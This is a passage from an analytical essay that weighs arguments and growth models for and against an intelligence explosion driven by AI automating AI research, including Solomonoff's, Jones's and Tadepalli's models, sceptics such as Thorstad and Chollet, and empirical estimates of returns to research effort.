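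In words, cheaper computing buys more machine researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + A × (c² − 1)/2

The c² makes the growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity at a definite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gave the time as 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. (Solving the equation again gives slightly shorter times, of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore delays the explosion by only 17 years. With R at 0.1, the model runs like this:

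| Computing power per dollar | Size of research community | Years elapsed | Years for the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| infinite | infinite | 11.0 | – |

The doublings shorten more slowly than in Yudkowsky's series, because the machines have to be bought before they can help.

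Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but only 100 million after forty years of falling prices. The process would then begin in 2025 and, with spending of ten million dollars a year, reach the infinity in about 2036, provided that somebody had worked out how to make the hardware think. He expected the research community to grow by a factor of at least 100 in those eleven years, though he didn't take the infinity literally.

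The model assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, that machines can do every part of that research, and that twice as many machines get twice as much done. It leaves out the time that people or machines need to test a new chip and build a factory for it. Solomonoff himself thought the weakest point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. He could see new technologies that might sustain the fall for several more factors of ten, but beyond that he admitted to having only a faith based on past performance.

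### Growth has sped up before

A different argument, from economic history, is that if growth has already sped up enormously, a further jump would have precedents. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the long acceleration of growth by a loop much like von Foerster's. He argued that anyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology improves faster when there are more people to have ideas.

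Kremer found that population growth had risen roughly in line with population from a million years ago until recent times. He also compared places that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order of size. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. This ranking is what Kremer's theory predicts, though five places are a small sample and they differed in more than size.

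Falling birth rates later weakened the feedback loop between population and technology. AI could restore it in another form, because a company that wants more machine researchers can buy more computers instead of waiting for people to be born and grow up.

The economist Robin Hanson describes economic history as a sequence of separate growth modes rather than Kremer's single accelerating curve. In Hanson's account, which he began in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold with the shift to farming and 60-fold with the shift to industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

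Hanson called the evidence for another jump in growth weak. Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and estimates of premodern output are rough. The history is more useful as a reply to people who rule out such a large change in growth, since a farmer in 1500 who did the same would have been wrong.

### Laboratories that aim to automate their own research

Chalmers pointed out that the loop doesn't have to start with human-level AI. A system worse than people at most things could start it if it could design better systems. The current version of the argument relies on this point, since it requires only AI that can do AI research, which several companies are trying to build.

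In *Automating AI Research*, Clark collected AI companies' stated aims in May 2026. OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September of that year. Anthropic was publishing work on automated researchers that would study how to make AI safe. Google DeepMind was the most guarded of the three, but favored automating such safety research "when feasible". A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised $500 million to automate AI research. These plans show that disinclination, one of Chalmers's defeaters, isn't holding the companies back at present, though they don't show that the companies will succeed.

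*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the case. It was written by researchers at universities, institutes and AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper treats recursive self-improvement as growth in a company's research workforce, since each better AI system adds to that workforce. If AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

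Solomonoff's feedback loop depended on better hardware, but Chan and colleagues focus on a software intelligence explosion, because a company can put an improved AI system to work almost at once, while new chips take years to make. They acknowledge that earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Better chips, for example, ran better tools for designing chips. But people still did much of that work, which limited its pace. AI may be different because each research task it takes over lets the next software advance speed up a larger share of the research.

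They also discuss factors that could slow progress, such as diminishing returns and a shortage of compute for experiments, and find the evidence mixed but consistent with an explosion. They say that automation hasn't yet raised productivity enough to trigger one, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

In *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026), Marina Favaro and Clark respond to the objection that AI lacks research taste, the judgment of which problems matter and which results to trust. They argue that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between, they say, comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI is already good at. Even if people always had to choose the direction, each of them could guide far more work than before.

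In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

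The other experiment tested judgment more directly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next, and had AI models suggest a next step. A judge model, given the outcome of the researcher's choice, rated the best model's suggestion as better 64 percent of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time.

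Favaro and Clark think the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results. They consider full recursive self-improvement plausible but "not inevitable", and a stall unlikely. Clark contributed to all three of these documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate authors would be.

In his own essay, Clark estimated about a 60 percent chance that a leading model will be able to train its successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30 percent chance for 2027. He gave 2027 a lower chance because he thought research needed some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. OpenAI's later release, in October, of hundreds of AI-written mathematical results weakens this reason for expecting a delay. If 2028 ends without such a system, Clark would conclude that the current approach has some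 fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a way past it.

His forecast is about automated research, which would not be enough by itself for an explosion. A model might train its successor without any help, but the successor might be only slightly better, and each later gain might be smaller still, as in the series that stops at 21 percent.

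## The case that no singularity will happen

In most fields of research, each advance eventually takes more effort than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad expects the same of AI research. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the growth that supporters of the singularity hypothesis expect to follow.

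### The growth that an explosion needs

Supporters often imagine a machine a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as a person. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and if it doubled every two years, the increase would take twenty. Most supporters therefore assume faster growth. In the hyperbolic model that Thorstad takes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim of such fast growth starts out improbable, so its supporters need strong evidence that the growth will happen and last. One reply is that economic growth has sped up enormously before, as Hanson's history shows, but those shifts took generations rather than the year and a half in Bostrom's model.

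Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. He expects AI research to slow down no matter who does it, because the remaining problems will be harder. He expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow it further.

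The comparison leaves out how many people are fishing. Each doubling of transistor counts took more research than the last, but the doublings continued for decades because the industry kept adding researchers and money. In an intelligence explosion, each advance would add to the supply of researchers. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which is what r measures. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already allow for falling research productivity. But he is right that even a slow decline compounds over many rounds, so a feedback loop that speeds up progress at first could still fade.

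He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling in 2022 and found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

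But whether such gains are linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten times as many points as the opponent, and one with an 800-point lead a hundred times as many. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in this ratio, and neither number measures intelligence directly. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks supporters to say what they are measuring.

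### The arguments for that growth

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the gap between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but didn't design computers. Both objections seem right.

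Bostrom models the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as optimization power (the design effort going into the AI) divided by recalcitrance (the effort each unit of improvement takes). If effort rises in proportion to intelligence (I) and recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to I, so growth is exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom needs recalcitrance to fall as 1/I, which makes the growth rate proportional to I².

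Bostrom finds support for this in Moore's law. If capacity doubles every eighteen months with constant effort, each unit of improvement must be getting easier. But the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which suggests that improvement was getting harder. This is Thorstad's most damaging point, because it removes Bostrom's main evidence for hyperbolic growth. The eighteenfold figure doesn't measure how hard it is to improve software, which matters more for a software intelligence explosion.

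Thorstad says none of his reasons makes an explosion physically impossible. They put the burden of proof on its supporters, and he concludes that nobody should have much confidence yet that one will happen. That conclusion is reasonable given the philosophical arguments he examined, but his case doesn't support his remark that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial."

### Whether intelligence can run away inside one machine

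François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a more radical objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017).

Chollet argued that intelligence is always the ability to solve particular problems in particular surroundings. An octopus is suited to its own way of life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture never fully acquire language. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had nothing to read and few intellectual challenges, so most of that ability went unused. Chollet concluded that improving a brain by itself would achieve little, because a person's body, surroundings and culture also limit what they can do. He also argued that since it takes a whole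 civilization to build AI, a single AI system couldn't build a better one any more than a single person could.

He supported the first step with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that most of those problems are pure noise, while the real world has patterns. For a coin with an unknown bias, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, or about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule adapts to any bias, whereas a program that always answers 73 percent is right only for coins with that bias. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails strictly alternated. One mind can therefore be more general than another even if none is good at everything, so the theorem fails as an objection.

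The argument from culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for three days. But Go has exact rules, so a program can play any number of games and always determine who won. By contrast, researchers testing whether a drug works have to give it to patients and wait for the results.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns this into a model in which intelligence helps an agent choose what to test but doesn't shorten the test. An agent recognizes the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of the ideas are good, its chance of picking a good one is β + (1 − β)p. When one idea in ten is good, an agent with a β of 0.9 is 4.8 times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. It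 can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare good ideas are. This cap is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is the ratio of the two βs and would be a thousand if the slower agent's β were 0.0009. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker for purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

AI companies want to run vast numbers of AI researchers, rather than the lone brain in a jar that Chollet pictures. These researchers would have learned from much of what people have written and could use one another's results. If intelligence resides mostly in civilization, such a population would have a good part of what Chollet thinks a single machine lacks, though it would still depend on people for chips, electricity and laboratories.

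### Speed without greater intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argued that an explosion of speed might not look like an explosion of intelligence to anyone. He imagined a society of minds living in a simulated world. If engineers doubled the computer's speed, the minds and their surroundings would speed up together, so the inhabitants would notice nothing unless they could see the outside world, which would seem to run at half speed. If the computer sped up hyperbolically, they could live through an endless future in a finite time by our clocks without ever becoming cleverer. People outside would soon be unable to follow events and might see only something like random noise.

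Hutter also considered whether intelligence has a ceiling. Nobody can outplay a perfect player of tic-tac-toe, however fast they think. He and Shane Legg developed a scale from zero to one that measures how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the top score, which no real computer can reach. Intelligence could approach that ceiling gradually, without what we would call an explosion. But the same progress goes to infinity if the score, I, is converted to 1/(1 − I), so the choice of scale matters here as much as it did in chess. Hutter doubted that people are already near the ceiling, though he couldn't rule it out.

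He thought a singularity might happen this century, and under the definition used here an explosion of speed could count as one, because people would be unable to follow it. A brief aside in his paper challenges supporters more, because he found an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms. If he was right, that would rule out a software intelligence explosion, but he gave little argument for this view.

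### Invention, products and adoption

Other skeptics focus less on how fast AI improves than on how fast people can put it to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in a 2025 essay and restated it that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity, and call it "normal" because they expect it to affect the world through the same slow process as other powerful technologies.

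That process has several stages, which Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate with programming. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Early adopters then make simple apps with the editor, and eventually software might be tailored to each person. Each stage has its own speed limit. People need time to learn new habits, and organizations and laws usually take longer to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

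Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. But use of the thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, which shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can fall.

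Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress is strictly limited. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the disagreement to where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect researchers to depend on feedback from real-world use.

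Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest when applied to AI research itself. An AI company can use its own system to do research as soon as the system is good enough, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Slow adoption is good evidence that the economy will change slowly, but much weaker evidence that research inside the company will. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes one scenario in which automated research speeds up AI progress dramatically while most of the public hardly notices, and pundits complain that the promised revolution never came. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

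### Sixty years without an explosion

The usual argument for catastrophe is that an intelligence explosion will lead to superintelligence, and then to lethal misalignment. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that nobody had observed what any of these steps required, sixty years after Good's paper. He argued that the story, amplified by an investment bubble, mainly serves to distract people from the power that a few companies are gathering.

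His central claim still holds at the end of 2026. No AI system has been shown to keep improving itself without people. Richard Socher, whose start-up is trying to build self-improving AI, said it would take years, according to The New York Times' *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026).

Some of El Louadi's other claims are out of date. He wrote that every experiment in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then leveled off. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, had left an AI agent to improve one of the company's models overnight. It ran 37 experiments and achieved a 19 percent gain. The Anthropic agents that studied how to supervise stronger models also far outperformed the human researchers. In both cases people set the goal and the agents weren't improving themselves, so neither is a complete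 self-improvement loop. But AI now does more of the work in that loop than he acknowledged. He also called current models "narrow", which no longer fits now that AI produces original mathematics. He may still be right that people have been responsible for every major new architecture.

Two of El Louadi's charts were weak evidence even in 2025. He calculated the first, which shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, from the growth of compute. His formula assumes a smooth relationship between compute and performance, so the chart could not have shown AI systems speeding up their own progress. The second shows annual spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so models that already do well have little room for large gains. He also quotes a review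 of self-improvement by "McKenzie et al." that is missing from his reference list.

Like the failed forecasts, the sixty years are weak evidence against Good's loop, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do AI research. The absence of lethal misalignment is weak evidence for a similar reason, since nobody can observe whether a system would kill many people until it is able to. A story that is convenient for powerful companies can still be true. El Louadi himself accepts that the record doesn't rule out a later acceleration.

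### What would change the skeptics' minds

Some of these skeptics doubt that AI will ever far exceed people, and others think it might but expect the world to change gradually anyway. Chollet is in the first group, and so, for practical purposes, are Thorstad and El Louadi. Luuk's argument belongs in the second group because its premise is that a superintelligent agent exists. Narayanan and Kapoor belong to both. They say impacts will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

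Thorstad already accepts that growth can be rapid for a while, so one impressive leap shouldn't persuade him. By his own argument, he would have to see several generations of AI, each designed largely by the one before, with gains that didn't shrink on a measure chosen in advance. El Louadi asks for "concrete, replicable evidence" of the required abilities and failures, and fewer such generations might be enough for him.

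To change his mind, Chollet would have to see an AI system design a better one without a large human organization around it. The journalist Derek Thompson also quotes him making a claim that is easier to check, that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end. A single job that AI could do entirely would refute the second part, but an AI that could do all of a translator's work might still be unable to improve itself.

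Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think human forecasters are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes the tools people use, so a fair contest would let the human team use software too.

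If AI won such contests easily, that would count against their view of superintelligence but not their view of adoption. They say that even a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view of adoption. They would give up that view only if they saw better AI remove the outside obstacles, for instance if hospitals and air traffic control reorganized themselves around it within a year or two.

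## Whether automated AI research would keep speeding up

Thorstad expects AI research to slow as it gets harder, while Chan and colleagues think automation could add researchers fast enough to make up for the difficulty. Economists measured both effects in other industries long before AI could do research.

### Why ideas get harder to find

People usually find the easy ideas first, as in Thorstad's fishing comparison, and not only in drug research. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that computer hardware and agriculture had also needed more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress. AI developers have used up some easy gains too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting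 a poor balance between model size and the amount of training data.

The research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, a little over four doublings. Transistor counts doubled roughly 21 times in that period, about once every two years, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors. That ratio is r, the returns to research effort. An r of 5 didn't make chip progress accelerate explosively, because better chips didn't create more chip researchers.

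The figure for chips doesn't apply directly to AI. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. In a software intelligence explosion only the labor would grow, so r would be lower.

### Jones's equation

The usual model comes from a 1995 paper on economic growth by Charles Jones. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

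A is the quality of AI software. If this year's methods need a third of the training compute that last year's needed for the same performance, A has tripled. E is effective research labor, the number of researchers adjusted for their productivity. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

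Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. To keep growth steady, E has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time A doubles, which equals 2^(1/r) because r is λ/β. With an r of 2, a company needs 41 percent more researchers after each doubling, and with an r of 0.5 it needs four times as many.

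Now suppose AI does all the research, and that the effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. The equation becomes

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce. If r is 2, the company needs only 41 percent more researchers to keep the growth rate constant, so the surplus speeds up growth. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as many but has only twice as many, so growth slows. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. Li and colleagues proved that the threshold is still 1 in their version, where improvements of random size arrive at random times, so chance affects when the explosion happens but not whether it does.

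The assumption that E grows in proportion to A is sound if better software reduces the computing power needed to run AI, because doubling efficiency then lets the same computers run twice as many copies. The assumption is less certain if better software reduces the computing power needed for training, and the company uses what it frees up to train a more capable model. The company then has better researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers would match a better one. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality in this case too, but call the assumption potentially questionable.

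### How the doublings add up

Li and colleagues use an r of 1.386, which is a λ of 1.40 divided by a β of 1.01. The difference, λ − β, is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 months and the third takes 2.6.

The table compares this with one case where r is exactly 1 and another where β is still 1.01 but λ is only 0.71, which makes r about 0.7.

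| Doubling of software quality | Months if r is 1.386 | Months if r is 1 | Months if r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 4.5 | 23.7 |
| Total for nine doublings | 17.3 | 40.5 | 107 |
| Total for all doublings | 19.0 | infinite | infinite |

When r is 1.386, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.763 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take 4.5/(1 − 0.763) months in total, or about 19. Even if the model and its settings were exactly right, luck would make the date uncertain. In the random version of the model, if each improvement doubles software quality, there is a 90 percent chance that the explosion takes between about 10 and 32 months.

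When r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last, so the explosion fades out. Progress continues, but the twentieth doubling takes more than nineteen years.

The value of r mainly determines whether the acceleration would last, so an r below 1 doesn't rule out a dramatic period. Suppose automation multiplied the research workforce by ten overnight. With a λ of 0.71, progress would immediately become about five times as fast. It would then slow to its original pace over about sixteen months, but by then software quality would have doubled almost eight times, an improvement of more than 200-fold. Real automation would arrive more gradually and spread out the burst, but people might still be unable to keep up.

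### Estimates from past progress

If research labor and software quality have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labor. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this kind of ratio in "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025). They compared how quickly efficiency had doubled in different areas of AI with the growth of research inputs, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4. Both later co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, so the two papers aren't independent.

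*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. It measured software quality by how much less training compute newer methods needed to reach the same performance, and research labor by the number of papers published in each field. Its central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9.

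For comparison, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) estimated r for computer vision, and Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) estimated it for computer chess.

| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
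| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The chess estimate is the lowest, and it deserves particular attention because chess has the best record of progress. Chess programs have had ratings for decades, so researchers can follow their progress over time, whereas in the other fields they have only an average rate. Chess programs have little in common with language models, though, so the low r is a reason for caution rather than a better estimate.

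The data on research labor are worse, because it is hard to decide which papers to count. Language models depend on residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers and came largely from computer vision. Counting only papers about language would leave out that research, but adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort without papers, using OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of staff since late 2022. By their figures, software quality tripled each year while the combined research input grew slightly faster, which gives an r of about 0.96. For language models, changing the measure of research effort cuts r in half and moves it below the threshold. The OpenAI measure leaves out what the company learned from researchers elsewhere, which is the opposite of the weakness in a broad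 count of papers. Including academic research, which grew more slowly, would probably raise r again.

Another problem is that all these estimates come from years when AI companies were rapidly buying more compute, and some software improvements, such as the Transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues accept that estimates of r may therefore be too high for a period when compute hardly grows, which is the period that matters for a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under one standard assumption about how research combines labor with compute, fixed compute would cut all their estimates to a third and put them below 1.

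But most estimates may be too low, because they count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and leave out later training and better tools. They may also undervalue gains in ability, because even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

I would not expect more analysis of the same historical data to resolve this.

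### A tenfold faster pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They got the values of 1.40 and 1.01 by averaging the exponents for the three fields. Progress would become ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings of software quality. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, this would take about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

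The calculation is correct, but its result depends on more than r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.386, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

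The starting pace matters too. The OpenAI calculation used a threefold improvement per year, or a doubling every 7.6 months. At that starting pace, the speed-up would take 29 months with the original exponents and about four and a half years with the halved ones. Any of these speed-ups would be remarkable, but a government could do much more to prepare in four and a half years than in seventeen months.

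The calculation also requires r to stay the same while software improves more than 350-fold. Chan and colleagues agree that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. By one estimate, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a 350-fold improvement, or about 8.5 doublings, takes about six years. On that estimate, the field has already made this much software progress, but the calculation requires it to happen with little growth in compute.

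Applying Jones's equation at such speeds is a bigger extrapolation, because he designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the research workforce could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years.

### Why capability and efficiency both matter

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable. If it were literally true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance group GovAI, finds this implausible and so divides research into tasks.

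In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute. Compute here means the compute a company uses to run its AI researchers, which the company holds fixed. An AI system that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient rather than more capable, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it with less compute.

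If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. AI gets ever cheaper at the tasks it can do, but people still have to do the rest, and extra work on one task can't fully replace work on another. Compared with what the human staff could produce alone, research output can never exceed

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ measures how well one task can substitute for another. With Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90 percent of them. Cheaper AI can bring research closer to the ceiling, but only greater capability can raise it.

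If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the company runs out of AI labor, because the same computers have to cover every new kind of work AI takes on. If those computers supply as much labor as the human staff, total research output can never be more than double what the people could produce alone, however many tasks AI learns to do. Efficiency gains work like population growth for AI researchers. Without them, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

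An explosion therefore requires two numbers to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When A rises by 1 percent, AI's research output per unit of compute rises by η percent, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ percent. The smaller of η and μ determines how strongly progress eventually accelerates.

In this model, an explosion is possible if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough, even though it never reaches zero. Waiting for the last human task to disappear would therefore be a poor way to detect an explosion. If AI could do everything, the capability condition would no longer apply, and only the efficiency condition would remain. This is the earlier condition that r be above 1, with r measured by the compute needed to run AI rather than to train it.

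### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The model uses continuous growth rates, which are 0.92 and 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress steady.

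The growth rate of efficiency is an average of four estimates, with half the weight on the first:

| Source of estimate | Efficiency growth rate | Efficiency returns on this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prices for running open models at a fixed score, adjusted for better hardware | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1.07 |
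| Training improvements that help at every scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The last estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but 2,700-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The other changes produced a gain of only 2.6-fold over those eleven years. If most software progress depends on growing compute, an explosion without such growth looks very unlikely. But the model depends on the efficiency of running AI, not training it, so it is reasonable to give this estimate a low weight.

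The result depends just as much on how staff are counted. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23 percent a year. Dividing by that rate instead would put efficiency returns at 4 or more.

Capability is harder to measure because no public list of all AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

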